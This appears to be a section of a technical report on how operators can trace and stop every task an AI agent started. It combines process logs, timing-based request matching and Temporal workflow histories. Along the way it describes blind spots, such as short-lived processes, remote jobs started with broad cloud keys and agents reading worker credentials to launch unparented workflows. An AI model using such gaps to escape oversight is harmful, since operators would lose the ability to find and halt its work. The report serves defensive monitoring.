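The measured length includes the time to start and finish the process, so a 5-millisecond request lasted about 16 milliseconds. With only 30 attempts, the true rate behind the 60 percent in the first row could be between 42 and 75 percent, which is still below the simple estimate. Wong and Chen attribute some of the unevenness to scheduling and start-up delays.

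A missed process can also make a wrong match look unique. Suppose B and an unrelated agent both run a script called `report.py` at about the same time. B's script finishes in 16 milliseconds and the collector misses it, while the other agent's script is still running. ExecWeave finds exactly one match and links B's command to the other agent's process. If the collector had recorded both processes, ExecWeave would have added no link. When Wong and Chen removed the true process from a test and left one similar process behind, the rule could make this mistake. A much simpler rule, which compared only the program's path, did as well as the full rule on their tests.

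Polling is good enough to show that G exists, because G keeps running. But it may miss F, and without a record of F there may be no recorded path from B to G. If F ends before the collector first polls, G will already have its new parent by then.

The collector was also expensive. Across three workloads, it increased running time by between 62.3 and 408.8 percent:

| Workload | Without the collector | With it | Median increase |
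|---|---|---|---|
| 64 rounds of file work | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
| 4,000 rounds | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
| 20,000 rounds | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

The times include starting and stopping the collector, which explains part of the large increase for the shortest job. Agent-Warden, which records events as they happen, slowed a demanding mixture of process starts and file operations by only 0.2 to 3.5 percent. The machines and workloads differed, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they suggest that a company running agents on Linux should prefer kernel events to polling, both for lower overhead and for more complete records.

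ExecWeave can also run on Linux with strace, a tool that reports the requests a process and its descendants make to the kernel. Tracing this way removes the gaps between lists, but Wong and Chen published no controlled measurement of its overhead.

In their one test with a real agent framework, AutoGen, all three agent references in the trace pointed to the same process. R and A would look the same in process records, so the trace is still needed to tell which of them ran a command, even where the kernel's record is complete.

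Observed records need protection too. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues distinguish how a record was produced from how well it is protected against changes. The kernel writes its log independently of what B reports, but if B can edit the log file, the log is no safer than B's own account. ExecWeave can check its files against a stored list of their original contents, but Wong and Chen warn that this doesn't protect against someone who can change both the files and the list. The machine should send its process log to another machine as the log is written.

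### Where one machine's records end

B runs on a different machine from R, so even a complete process log on R's machine doesn't contain F or G. Each machine that can run agents needs its own collector, and the logs need a shared value, such as the root identifier, to connect them.

Kernel records are also unavailable if the agent's commands run in a sandbox that an outside provider manages. The company can't attach eBPF programs to the provider's kernel, so it has to rely on whatever process information the provider supplies.

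Suppose F also deploys a service with a cloud provider. The evidence on B's machine is a process running the provider's command-line program, the program's arguments and a connection to the provider's address. The command exits within seconds, but the service keeps running on machines that B's collector can't observe. Killing F's control group ends G but not the service. A job set up in a remote scheduler is similar, except that there may be no process anywhere until the job is due.

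Calls to hosted models and remote MCP servers have the same boundary. AgentSight can read F's messages to a model if F uses an encryption library that AgentSight monitors, which might reveal that F is acting as an agent. It can't show what a remote tool did after receiving a request.

The record of which agent started remote work therefore has to be created before the request is sent. A company can require agents to deploy services and schedule jobs only through tools that save a "started by" record before sending the request and label the new service with R's root identifier. Many cloud providers allow such labels. F can bypass these tools if it has a general-purpose key that gives it direct access to the provider. Giving F only a key that can't deploy services or create schedules would prevent that.

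The operator should collect this evidence before shutting down B's machine. A shutdown stops F and G, although G will start again with the machine if F arranged for that. It also erases the environment variables, control groups and labels that existed only in memory. By freezing B's control group first, the operator has time to copy them, along with the arguments and network connections of any process that may have started work elsewhere.

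## Inferring missing connections from logs and traffic

Suppose B's request to the outside company passes through a gateway, an old program that forwards requests from many of the company's agents. The gateway has no instrumentation and drops the trace context. B's request reaches it at 0 milliseconds, and a request from an unrelated agent arrives 5 milliseconds later. Two calls then leave for the outside company. Each starts a job, and one of the jobs is E. The operator has the times of all four messages but no identifier that connects a request to a call.

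Researchers have worked on this problem for over twenty years, because many companies run software that they can't modify. They treat each program as a *black box* and use only what they can observe from outside. Software can fairly easily match a message sent by one machine to its receipt by another with high accuracy, because both machines can record the same network addresses, port numbers and position in the data stream. It is harder to match a request entering the gateway to the call that comes out, because the two have nothing in common that an observer can see.

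### Average delays

In 2003, Aguilera and colleagues tried to infer causes from logged messages alone, using two algorithms. *Precise, Scalable and Online Request Tracing for Multi-tier Services of Black Boxes* (Sang, Zhan and colleagues, 2010) later reviewed both. The *nesting* algorithm assumes that every call gets a reply. If a call starts and ends while the gateway is still handling a request, the request may have caused the call. The *convolution* algorithm doesn't need replies. It compares the times when messages arrive and leave, and looks for a delay at which the two series line up.

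Sang and colleagues class both algorithms as imprecise. The convolution algorithm gives average response times and can't rebuild the path of a single request. An engineer could use it to learn that the gateway typically takes 100 milliseconds. The operator would learn only that agents' requests lead to calls to the outside company, not which call was B's.

### Matching by thread

PreciseTracer, a system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, can follow individual requests. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Request Tracing and Performance Debugging for Multi-tier Services of Black Boxes*, describe how it works:

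1. On each machine, it records in the kernel whenever a program sends or receives a message, along with the time, the thread, the addresses and the message's size.
2. It connects each sending to the matching receipt. A message sent in two parts may arrive in three, so it adds up the sizes until they agree.
3. It connects each event to the previous event in the same thread, provided both belong to the same request.
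4. It follows these connections from the moment a request arrives until the final reply leaves.

The team tested PreciseTracer on a model auction website on a cluster of eight machines, with between 100 and 1,000 simultaneous clients. To learn the true request paths, they changed the website's code to pass a request ID along, then checked whether PreciseTracer could find the same paths without it. It got every path right, even when the machines' clocks disagreed by half a second. It can tolerate this because it compares times only within one machine.

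This perfect score depends on the assumption that each thread handles only one request at a time. If the gateway works that way, the thread that received B's request also sends B's call, and the operator has found E.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) brought automatic tracing to modern cloud software in *Network-Centric Distributed Tracing with DeepFlow*. DeepFlow uses eBPF, the same kernel mechanism as AgentSight. According to *CrossTrace* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), DeepFlow matches messages between machines by their network details and, within a program, matches requests to calls by thread.

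Many newer programs break the assumption. Some receive a request in one thread and pass it to another, while others use one thread for many requests and switch between them during waits. If the gateway does the latter, a thread log could look like this:

```
  0 ms   thread 7 receives B's request and waits for a file
  5 ms   thread 7 receives the other agent's request and waits
100 ms   thread 7 sends a call     (in fact for B)
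105 ms   thread 7 sends a call     (in fact for the other agent)
```

A rule that attributes each call to the thread's most recent request would attribute both calls to the other agent. B's list would omit E, and the other agent's owner would see two jobs instead of one.

### When timing settles the match

Without useful thread numbers, the operator can match calls to requests only by their times. Suppose each request leads to exactly one call. If the first call had left at 3 milliseconds, it would have to be B's, because the other request hadn't arrived yet. The second call would then belong to the other agent.

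In the log above, both requests arrived before either call left, so there are two possible matches. If the calls left in order, both delays were 100 milliseconds. If they crossed, B's delay was 105 milliseconds and the other agent's was 95. Which is more likely depends on how much the gateway's delay usually varies. Let *g* be the gap between the requests, *h* the gap between the calls, and *s* the standard deviation of the delay. If delays follow a normal distribution and don't affect each other, then

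odds that the calls left in order = e^(*gh*/*s*²) to 1

The average delay cancels out. With both gaps at 5 milliseconds:

| Standard deviation of the delay | Probability that the first call is B's |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | over 99.99% |
| 2 ms | 99.8% |
| 5 ms | 73% |
| 20 ms | 52% |

At 20 milliseconds, the times are hardly better than a coin toss, and no cleverer algorithm could extract more from them.

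Heavy traffic shortens the gaps between requests, so each call has more requests that could have caused it. At 200 requests a second, each taking 100 milliseconds, the gateway has about 20 requests open at any moment. If ten of them overlap completely, there are 3,628,800 ways to match ten requests to ten calls.

Matching by elimination doesn't work if the gateway has cached one of the two answers, because it then makes only one call. Suppose it makes that call at 100 milliseconds. If the delay averages 100 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 5, the probability that the call is B's is 62 percent, down from 73 percent when there were two calls to match.

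Long delays usually vary more and let more candidates accumulate. If a queue receives 50 messages a second and a message may wait up to ten minutes, a job could belong to any of 30,000 messages. For the delayed job D, timing is useless unless the operator already knows that C scheduled something for 45 days later.

### Rules learned from counterexamples

An observer who knows what a program normally does can rule out some matches. If the gateway always checks an account before calling the outside company, a call sent to that company before B's account check can't be B's.

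Software can learn rules about the order of steps from logs of past requests. The Mystery Machine (Chow et al., 2014) is a well-known example. It starts by assuming every possible rule, including both that step X always finishes before step Y starts and that Y always finishes before X starts. It then discards any rule that a logged request breaks. The rules that remain after many requests are probably real.

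A false rule can also go undetected by chance. One that fails in 1 percent of requests has a 37 percent chance of holding for 100 requests, but only a 0.004 percent chance of holding for 1,000. The gateway's rules are easy to learn because it handles thousands of requests, whereas R runs only once.

The Mystery Machine can't find E on its own, because it learns from requests whose identifiers did arrive. Ashok, Harsh and colleagues (2024) make this point in *TraceWeaver* and class The Mystery Machine as a way to learn how services depend on each other, not which request caused which call. But they use the same kind of elimination to prepare for matching calls to requests. They send requests through a test copy of the software one at a time, so that calls from different requests can't be confused, and delay each outgoing call in turn. If delaying the account check also delays the call to the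 outside company, the gateway must wait for the check before making that call.

### Matching all the calls together

TraceWeaver combines these rules with timing. It takes the start and end times of every request and call, plus the list of calls each type of request makes and their order. For each service, it then works through these steps:

1. For each request, it lists the sets of calls that fit the times and the rules.
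2. It estimates how long the service usually waits before each call.
3. It scores each possible set by how typical its delays are, and keeps the best five for each request.
4. It chooses one set per request so that no call belongs to two requests and the total score is as high as possible.
5. It uses this answer to improve the estimates in step 2, and repeats.

For step 2, TraceWeaver can calculate the average delay before matching requests to calls, even though the individual delays depend on the matches. In the gateway example, the requests arrived at 2.5 milliseconds on average and the calls left at 102.5, so the average delay is 100 milliseconds whichever request caused which call. TraceWeaver starts from this average and a rough estimate of the spread.

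To account for caching, it compares the expected number of calls with the number observed. If 1,000 calls are expected and 900 appear, it adds 100 placeholders, which it can assign to requests that seem to have made no call. It has no equivalent for retries, which add calls that the rules don't predict.

TraceWeaver's other assumptions limit its use for agents. One is that a service replies only after all the calls it made have finished, which excludes anything left running in the background, such as process G. Another is that the type of request determines which calls may follow. Ashok and colleagues say the method can't handle programs that decide this from a request's contents, and agents decide it that way. The method could help with the gateway between B and the outside company, but not with working out what B did next.

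### How often the matches are right

| Method | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| PreciseTracer | auction website, 100 to 1,000 clients | 100% |
| Thread matching | benchmark applications, low load | about 80%, falling quickly as load rises |
| TraceWeaver | the same benchmark applications | 93%, against 70% for the best alternative |
| TraceWeaver | Alibaba's production traces | 80–99% |
| CrossTrace | hotel-booking requests, 250–500 at once | 98% |
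| CrossTrace | the same, over 1,000 at once | about 88–90% |

The thread-matching row gives results for Ashok and colleagues' own version of vPath, an older method that makes the same assumptions as DeepFlow, not for DeepFlow itself. For programs that pass requests between threads, they didn't have the numbers identifying the threads that did the work, so their version had to treat every request as the work of a single thread.

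The tests on production data were partly artificial too. Alibaba's data contained only 0.5 percent of its traces, which left requests far enough apart to match easily. TraceWeaver therefore moved them closer together to imitate a busy system. It also used only the 15 most common call patterns, whereas an agent may use a service in a way that nobody has before.

CrossTrace, from Huawei, uses nearly the same clues as TraceWeaver but matches the clearest cases first, which leaves fewer candidates for the rest. It finished the matching step in under two seconds in every test, while TraceWeaver took 20 to 200 times as long. Phan and colleagues created heavy traffic by shifting the times of 10,000 separate requests until they overlapped. In about 60 percent of the wrong matches, the true match had a less typical delay than the one CrossTrace chose. A faster or more thorough search wouldn't fix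 those errors, because the wrong match fits the expected timing better.

These accuracies are good enough for the work the tools were built for. In one experiment, TraceWeaver identified two services with hidden slowdowns on some requests, since a few wrong traces barely change an average. But the operator is asking about one call, and the trace for that call may be wrong. TraceWeaver does give each service a confidence score, based on how many requests got their first-choice match. On Alibaba's data, this score had a correlation of 0.89 with the true accuracy. A company could use it to decide which services to instrument first.

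### Marking packets instead of guessing

Recent systems rely less on inference because they send an ID along with each request. In CrossTrace, the kernel writes a span ID into the headers of the network packets that carry a request, and the kernel on the receiving machine can read it, so the application doesn't have to change. *ChainScope* (Hong, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with a trace ID at a lower level of the network, which works even if the application encrypts its messages.

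Inside a program, ChainScope still relies mainly on threads. For proxies such as the gateway, it keeps a queue of trace IDs for each thread and normally uses the oldest first, which would give the right answer in the log above. It also monitors how the proxy handles its connections to catch cases where calls leave out of order. Programs that share threads in more complicated ways need language-specific add-ons. Hong and colleagues report up to 2.2 times the accuracy of earlier tools in such complex cases. Another recent system, *FlowScope*, is also designed to correct the distorted traces that existing tools produce when programs handle many requests at once.

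A trace ID in a packet header is lost if the message passes through a broker, because the broker stores A's message without the packet and later delivers it to C's worker in a new one. The outside company's machines would also need the same software to read the ID.

### Clues in agents' own logs

An agent's log records the contents of messages, which network timing data doesn't include. If the outside company's reply to B included the job ID `job-8842`, the operator can search B's log for that ID instead of relying on timing.

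*AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of evidence to rebuild the connections between an agent's tool calls. A log lists the calls in order, but neighbouring calls may be unrelated. AgentTrails therefore looks for identifiers, filenames and web addresses in each tool's output. If one appears in the input of a later call, it records that the later call used the earlier result. It then looks for weaker signs of a connection, such as shared search terms, and records those connections only as candidates. A language model then reviews the draft and proposes changes. AgentTrails rejects any change that refers to something that doesn't exist or puts an effect before its cause, and it keeps exact matches, candidates and the model's changes separate.

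Those checks can catch impossible connections but not plausible false ones. The team has marked 234 connections by hand in ten logs to measure how often AgentTrails is right. They call the early results promising but had published no accuracy figures by July 2026. The reliability of an exact match also depends on how distinctive the matched value is. A long random job ID almost certainly refers to one job, while a filename such as `report.pdf` could appear in the logs of many unrelated agents.

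A match shows that a call used an earlier result, which PROV calls `wasInformedBy`, but the operator needs to know what started the task, which PROV calls `wasStartedBy`. The log supports both if the matched item is a job ID that a tool returned when it created the job.

*AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) has a much more impressive score, but that score is only weak evidence of how well it traces lineage. AgentTrace builds a graph from the logs of several agents working together, then searches backwards from an error for its original cause. The graph connects consecutive actions by the same agent, messages between agents, and actions that use each other's data. On 550 invented failures, AgentTrace ranked the true cause first in 94.9 percent of cases, compared with 68.5 percent for GPT-4 reading the whole log.

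Wang planted an error in each test and scored the method on finding that step, but nobody checked whether the connections in the graph were correct. A version that considered only each step's position scored 87.3 percent, and 60 percent of the planted errors were in the second or third step. Wang argues, plausibly, that early mistakes matter more in such systems. But because position alone was enough for a high score, a graph with many wrong connections could still have scored well. The tests also assumed accurate and complete logs, and an operator with such logs has fewer missing connections to find.

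*From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) comes closer to testing the connections themselves, because it compares its graphs with annotated ones, including a set curated by experts. But the graphs show how one error led to another, not which task started which.

### What a wrong guess costs

If the operator matches the gateway's two calls the wrong way round, B's list will wrongly include an unrelated agent's job and everything that job started. It will also omit E and everything E started.

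An inferred connection is therefore a candidate for someone to check. If there is no time to check, the decision depends on how the two harms compare. Let *p* be the probability that a task is a descendant. Stopping it is the better choice if

*p* > harm of stopping a bystander / (harm of stopping a bystander + harm of missing a descendant)

The threshold is 10 percent if leaving a descendant running is nine times as harmful as stopping a bystander, and 50 percent if the two are equally harmful.

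For the gateway, take the case where the first call is B's with a probability of 52 percent. The table gives the expected harm of each choice, counting the smaller of the two harms as 1:

| Choice | Missing E is 9 times worse | Equal harms | Stopping a bystander is 9 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop both jobs | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Stop only the likelier job | 4.8 | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| Stop neither | 9 | 1 | 1 |

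Stopping only the likelier job is a poor choice unless stopping the wrong job would do about as much harm as leaving B's job running. If B is stealing data, the operator should stop both jobs and apologise to the other agent's owner. If the other job might be running a hospital's appointment system, it is better to leave both alone until someone has found out which job is B's.

The formula needs a calibrated probability, which the tools' scores are not. The tools score candidates relative to each other, assuming that one of the recorded requests caused each call. But a call may come from a timer inside the gateway, and in *Backstitch* most of the unexplained roots were not lost parts of a user's request. A company can calibrate the scores by testing the method on requests whose true connections it knows, at the same level of traffic.

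Showing the operator several candidates can reduce the number of missed descendants. The correct match is among TraceWeaver's top five more often than it is ranked first. But at most one of the five can be correct, so stopping all five would have a precision of at most 20 percent. The longer list is useful for deciding what to check.

The operator can often check an inferred connection quickly. B's log may contain the job ID, or the outside company may be able to say what each job was asked to do. On the operator's own machines, pausing both candidates first means a false connection does much less harm, because a candidate that wasn't involved can usually resume where it left off. The operator should then save the result with the method that suggested it, the other candidates and the evidence that settled it, so that nobody later mistakes an inferred parent for a recorded one.

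## Event histories in durable workflow engines

A started the child workflow H through a durable workflow engine, which has to record H before running it, so the operator doesn't have to infer where H came from. Temporal is one such engine. Companies can run it themselves or use the hosted version, Temporal Cloud.

### Why the record has to exist

A Temporal workflow has two kinds of code. The *workflow code* determines what happens next. *Steps*, which Temporal calls Activities, do anything that might give a different result if run again, such as calling a model or sending a web request. Worker processes on the company's machines run both kinds, and a separate server, the Temporal Service, stores the event history.

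For H to be a child workflow, A must run as a workflow too. Suppose A's worker crashes just after A has called its model and started H. Another worker then takes over:

1. It fetches A's event history and runs A's workflow code from the beginning.
2. When the code reaches the model call, Temporal's library finds the model's response in the history and returns it without calling the model again.
3. When the code reaches the line that starts H, the library finds that H has already started and doesn't start it again.
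4. When the code gets past the last recorded event, A continues with new work.

This is called *replay*. Model calls have to be steps because a second call during replay might return a different answer, and A's code would then no longer match its history.

Temporal's *Events and Event History* describes the history as useful for debugging but essential for recovery. If a trace span goes missing, A runs exactly as before and nobody notices, but if H's start were missing from the history, the next replay would go wrong. A company therefore can't save money by keeping only 10 percent of its workflow events, as it can with traces.

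A workflow's trace and its event history can differ greatly while an agent is running. For agents built with OpenAI's tools, Temporal can send spans to an OpenTelemetry store, but it exports a workflow's spans only when the workflow completes, because otherwise every replay would send them again. On the third day of a four-day workflow, an operator may find nothing from the workflow code in the trace store, even though the event history already contains every finished step.

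### What the parent and the child record

When A starts H, the Temporal Service writes to two histories:

```
A's history                                  H's history

42  StartChildWorkflowExecutionInitiated
      workflow ID: H
      parent close policy: terminate

1  WorkflowExecutionStarted

parent: A, run a1

parent's event: 42
43  ChildWorkflowExecutionStarted
      workflow ID: H, run h1

57  ChildWorkflowExecutionCompleted
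      workflow ID: H, run h1
```

Event 42 in A's history records A's request to start H, before H exists. The history also contains H's input and the name of the queue from which a worker will collect H's work. H's first event identifies A and the event in A's history that led to H, so an operator can follow the connection in either direction. A tracing span, by contrast, records only its parent.

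An "initiated" event in a parent workflow's history doesn't prove that the child workflow ran. According to Temporal's *Child Workflows*, the parent has to stay open until its history contains the "started" event, or the child may never start. A "failed" event may follow instead, usually because another workflow already has the ID that the parent chose for the child. That workflow may belong to someone else, so the operator should check its first event before stopping it.

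The engine also records different events for starting a workflow and for sending information to one. If A's workflow code sends a message to an already running workflow, the engine records a *signal* in both histories, and the recipient's entry names A. In PROV's terms, the child events are evidence for `wasStartedBy` and the signal events are evidence for `wasInformedBy`.

### Finding all the child workflows

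Suppose R starts A and B as child workflows, and A starts H. Temporal's *v1.24.0* (2024) added two search fields, `RootWorkflowId` and `RootRunId`, which identify the workflow at the top of the tree. An operator can therefore list everything still running below R with one command:

`temporal workflow list --query "RootWorkflowId = 'R' AND ExecutionStatus = 'Running'"`

Developers don't have to add this root identifier themselves. If a larger workflow started R, the field contains that workflow's ID instead, and the operator has to search by `ParentWorkflowId`, one generation at a time.

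The search uses an index that Temporal updates separately from the histories. The index is usually updated after a short delay, but the delay can be several seconds or longer, and Temporal doesn't guarantee a maximum. If A started H two seconds ago, H may be missing from the list.

Looking up a workflow by its ID avoids the delay because it reads the main records. According to a reply to temporal_salmon in *Retrieving a parent workflows children/child executions*, this lookup also returns the workflow's open children. An operator can look up R, then its open children, then those children's open children. But if A has finished and left H running, this method misses H because A is no longer among R's open children. The index would still find H. It is safest to use both methods and repeat them after the shutdown.

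People can also see the whole tree in Temporal's web interface, under "Relationships".

Stopping a large tree of workflows takes time. Temporal's *System limits* lists a limit of one batch job at a time in each *namespace*, a separate section of a Temporal installation, and a batch job can act on up to 50 workflows a second. Stopping 3,000 workflows this way takes at least a minute, and those near the end of the list can start others while they wait to be stopped. If the operator stops parents before their children, fewer workflows can start new ones during the job.

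### What happens to H when A stops

Each child workflow has a *parent close policy*, which its parent sets when starting it. Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* gives three options:

| Policy | What happens to H when A closes | What is left for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| terminate (default) | Temporal ends H at once, with no chance to clean up | check for steps of H's that are still running |
| request cancel | Temporal sends H a cancellation request, and H can clean up first | wait for H to close, then check what its clean-up started |
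| abandon | H carries on | stop H separately |

The policy applies whether A succeeds, fails or times out, according to a reply in the Temporal forum thread *Parent and child workflow close policy*. Under the default, H therefore ends even if A finishes its work. Developers who want H to outlast A must choose "abandon", so the children most likely to survive a shutdown are those that developers meant to keep running.

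The operator can read each child's policy in its parent's history before stopping anything. If every child in R's tree has the default policy, terminating R also ends A, B and H. If R started A with "abandon", terminating R ends B but leaves A running. H also keeps running because its parent, A, hasn't closed.

If the operator terminates A, it closes immediately. If the operator requests cancellation instead, A's code can clean up first, and H's close policy doesn't take effect until A has closed.

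Ending a workflow doesn't necessarily interrupt a step that is already running on a worker. When a workflow cancels a step, the step receives the cancellation only when it next sends a *heartbeat*, a signal that it is still making progress. A step that starts 50 outside jobs without sending heartbeats may start all 50 before anyone can stop it.

Once A's run closes, its history can't grow, so A's workflow code can't start more children in that run. The operator then has a final list of A's child workflows, which a trace can't provide because a late span may always arrive. An engineer can still *reset* A, which creates a new run that continues from an earlier point in the history. A's work could then resume, as it could after someone replays a dead-letter queue.

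### Long runs and deleted histories

A workflow can run for as long as its developers like, but its history can't grow forever. These are the main limits:

| What is limited | Current limit |
|---|---|
| events in one run | 51,200, with warnings after 10,240 |
| size of one run's history | 50 MB, with warnings after 10 MB |
| open children of one workflow | 2,000 by default |
| time Temporal Cloud keeps a closed run | 30 days by default, adjustable from 1 to 90 |
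| longest timer on Temporal Cloud | 100 years |

Temporal terminates a workflow that exceeds either history limit, though companies that run their own servers can change the size limit. According to Temporal's *Workflow Execution limits*, a workflow with 2,000 open children can't start another until one of them closes, but each child can have 2,000 open children of its own.

If an agent does one thing at a time, each step typically adds six events to the history, three for the step and three for the workflow code that handles its result. The history then has room for about 8,500 steps, but it may reach its size limit sooner. Suppose each model call adds 4 KB to the conversation, and the history stores the whole conversation so far as the input to every call. After *n* calls, the inputs take up about 2*n*² KB, which reaches 50 MB at about 160 calls.

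An agent that runs for days therefore needs *continue-as-new*, which closes the current run and starts another with an empty history. The workflow ID stays the same, but each run has its own run ID:

```
workflow ID: A

run a1    starts H    closes on day 2    next run: a2
run a2                closes on day 4    next run: a3
run a3                still running
```

Each run's first event records the IDs of the previous run and the first run, so an operator can follow the chain in both directions. But someone who reads only the history of the current run, a3, won't find H. A search for `ParentWorkflowId = 'A'` covers all runs that Temporal still has.

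For the same reason, the operator should stop H by its workflow ID. A's history contains the ID of H's first run, which has already closed if H has since continued as new.

A forum reply in *Design for coordinator workflow with potentially large history* says that waiting for a child in the usual way doesn't work well when the parent continues as new, and suggests that each child signal the parent when it finishes. The documentation for close policies doesn't cover parents that continue as new, so a company should test what happens to H when A does.

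The retention window starts when a run closes. With the default setting, Temporal deletes a1's history on day 32, even if A is still running. H's first event still includes A's name, so the connection stays on record for as long as H's history exists.

This makes long delays easier to trace than with spans. Suppose C and D were workflows, and C started D as a child that waited 45 days on a timer. D would stay open for the whole 45 days, so its record of its parent would still exist when the timer ended, even though C's history would be gone. The developers would have to choose "abandon" for D, or Temporal would end it as soon as C finished.

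### Retried steps

Temporal automatically retries a failed step, but the event history shows only the last attempt. Suppose B's step asks the outside company to start job E, and only the third attempt gets a reply. B's history then contains:

```
71  ActivityTaskScheduled     call_provider
72  ActivityTaskStarted       attempt: 3, last failure: timed out
73  ActivityTaskCompleted     result: job-8842
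```

Either of the earlier attempts could have started a job before its connection failed. The operator can see from the attempt number that there were two earlier attempts, but the history contains no job ID for either and has details of only the second failure.

Temporal writes events 72 and 73 together when the step ends. Until then, the history contains only event 71 of the three, whether the step is waiting in a queue, running for the first time or on its tenth attempt. The operator can check the workflow's pending steps in the web interface to find out which.

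All three attempts share an ID because they belong to one scheduled step. B's tool can combine that ID with the workflow's run ID to make an idempotency key. If the model itself calls the tool again after an error, the call is a new step with a new ID, so the provider would treat it as a request for a second job.

A retried child workflow leaves a fuller record than a retried step. Each attempt is a separate run with its own history, and the first event in that history records that a retry policy started the run. The parent workflow's page may still omit some attempts. In *Temporal UI is not displaying Child workflows Retries inside parent Workflow page*, a developer reported that the page showed only the last attempt, although all of them appeared in the general list of workflows.

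### Agents that run as workflows

Temporal and OpenAI have built an integration for the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for writing agents in Python. Version 1.0.0, described in Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, runs the loop in which an agent chooses its next action as workflow code, and every model call as a step. Temporal's *Server Changelog* announced an early version of support for Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service that hosts agents, on 18 September 2026.

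What the history shows about a tool call depends on where the tool runs:

- A tool that developers have set up as a step appears with its input and result.
- A simple function that runs inside the workflow code has no step of its own.
- A tool that OpenAI hosts, such as web search, runs during the model call, so the history has one step for both.
- A call to an MCP server is a step, but the server works independently of Temporal, and the engine doesn't record what the server does afterwards.

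Subagents don't automatically become child workflows. If R calls A as a tool using the SDK's built-in method, A's model calls are steps in R's history. A then has no workflow ID of its own, so the operator can't stop A without stopping R. A child workflow that A's tool starts also has R as its recorded parent. A company that wants to stop subagents individually should start each one as a child workflow.

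The integration can also give an agent a sandbox, a feature that Temporal still labels "pre-release". Each command the agent runs in the sandbox is a separate step, and the history stores the command's output. If B used such a sandbox, its history would contain the command that ran script F but not process G, because the engine doesn't record the processes that a command starts.

### Work started outside the engine

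Even with R, A and B all running as workflows, the engine directly identifies only three of R's eight descendants:

| Task | What the engine's records contain |
|---|---|
| A, B and H | a workflow with its own history |
| C | the step in which A sent its messages, but not C itself |
| D | nothing |
| E | the step that called the outside company, and E's job ID if the step returned it |
| F | the step that ran the command |
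| G | nothing |

A search by `RootWorkflowId` therefore has 100 percent precision but 37.5 percent recall. The steps are still useful for finding C, E and F. The Temporal Service records that each step took place, but the result it records is whatever the step's code returned. If B's code starts two outside jobs and returns one job ID, the other job does not appear in the history.

Even a link between two Temporal workflows can be lost if a step starts the second one. Suppose code in one of A's steps starts a workflow, K, through Temporal's client library, as a website would. K has its own complete history, but its parent fields are empty because Temporal fills them in only for child workflows. K looks like a root, so a search from R misses it, and A's close policies don't apply to it.

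The `links` field of K's first event can also refer to the workflow that started K, and the event's `header` field can hold trace context if the client sent any. Temporal has a pre-release feature called Principal Attribution, which records the account responsible for each event. The Temporal Service takes the account from the caller's login, so client code can't forge it. If A's worker has its own account, the operator can search the histories for workflows that account started, but the feature doesn't help if all workers share one account.

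Starting K as a child from A's workflow code is better. Where that isn't possible, the step can attach the root agent's identifier to K as a custom search field. Temporal's *Search Attributes* describes a `KeywordList` field type that holds several values, which would suit a job like C that comes from two agents.

If one of A's steps creates a schedule, the step should likewise save the schedule's ID with R's root identifier, because each workflow that the schedule starts carries the schedule's ID but not A's.

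Temporal also offers *Nexus*, a way for a workflow to call a service in another namespace or outside Temporal. If B called the outside company through Nexus, B's history would contain an idempotency key, which the Temporal Service generates and sends with every attempt to start the job. For a long-running job, the history would also contain the token needed to cancel the job. B's program would then not have to save these identifiers itself, but the outside company would have to support Nexus.

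An agent could also start workflows without using any of its tools. For local testing, Temporal's integration offers a sandbox that runs commands on the worker's machine and gives them all of the worker's environment variables. Temporal warns that an agent can read secrets such as API keys this way. If one of those variables held the worker's Temporal credentials, the agent could start workflows directly, and those workflows would have no recorded parent. Temporal advises using a remote sandbox in production.

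### Other engines

Microsoft's Azure Durable Functions also rebuilds a workflow by replaying its history. A workflow can start another, called a sub-orchestration. AWS Step Functions follows a written definition of a workflow's states instead of replaying code. Its workflows can also start other workflows, but the developer has to include the parent's ID in the child's input to link the two.

Amazon's older Simple Workflow Service is closer to Temporal, and its event for starting a child has the same name. AWS's *StartChildWorkflowExecutionInitiatedEventAttributes* describes a similar policy for children, which applies when someone terminates the parent or the parent times out. Temporal's policy also applies when the parent finishes normally.

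Restate, a newer engine, has its own integration with OpenAI's Agents SDK, intended for agents that run for a long time or wait for human approval. If R ran on Temporal and one of its steps started an agent on Restate, Temporal's parent fields wouldn't include that agent. The step would have to pass R's root identifier to Restate and save the ID Restate returned.

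## Putting the records together to list an agent's descendants

No single kind of record covers R's whole tree. The workflow engine can identify H but not process G, and the process log on B's machine contains G but not H. To find all eight descendants, an operator has to combine the records into one graph and search it.

Suppose the operator starts looking three days after job C ran. R, A and B have ended, and their spans have reached the trace store. C and F have finished too. D is waiting in the job table, while E, G and H are still running. H kept running after A ended because A's developers chose the "abandon" policy for H.

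### Merging the records

1. Collect everything recorded since R started from the trace store, the job table, the workflow engine, the process logs and the saved details of outside calls.
2. Create one entry for each task and attach all of the task's identifiers to it.
3. Add an edge wherever a record shows that one task started another, and label the edge with the kind of evidence behind it.
4. Search the graph from R.
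5. Ask the system that runs each task whether the task is still running.

Mistakes are most likely in step 2, because each kind of record identifies tasks in its own way. Script F, for example, might appear twice:

```
trace store    span c2f1a9d04b7e3358, execute_tool run_command
process log    machine b-07, process 4127, started 14:02:31
```

If the process log also captured F's environment variables, including the span ID, the operator can safely treat the two entries as one task. Otherwise the operator has to match them by command and time, and may pick another agent's process. A wrong match is worse than a single false edge, because the combined entry then has the descendants of both tasks.

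Wong and Chen keep identity separate from cause. A request ID in two logs shows that both refer to the same request, but not that one event caused the other. They also count events separately from the records that support them. A's three messages to C are three events, whereas one message the store received twice is one event with two records.

Four labels are enough for the edges in step 3:

| Label | What it means | Example |
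|---|---|---|
| required | the system needs this record to run the task correctly | A's workflow history contains the start of H |
| observed | software outside both tasks recorded the start | the kernel log shows F starting G |
| reported | a program involved in the start recorded it | C's span has links to A's messages |
| inferred | someone matched the two tasks by time or content | a call left the gateway soon after B's request arrived |

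As in Wong and Chen's grading, a path is only as reliable as its weakest edge. If several paths lead to the same task, the operator can rely on the most reliable one. For example, if only a match by time connects B's command to F, but G's environment contains R's root identifier, then G has a second path that doesn't depend on the match.

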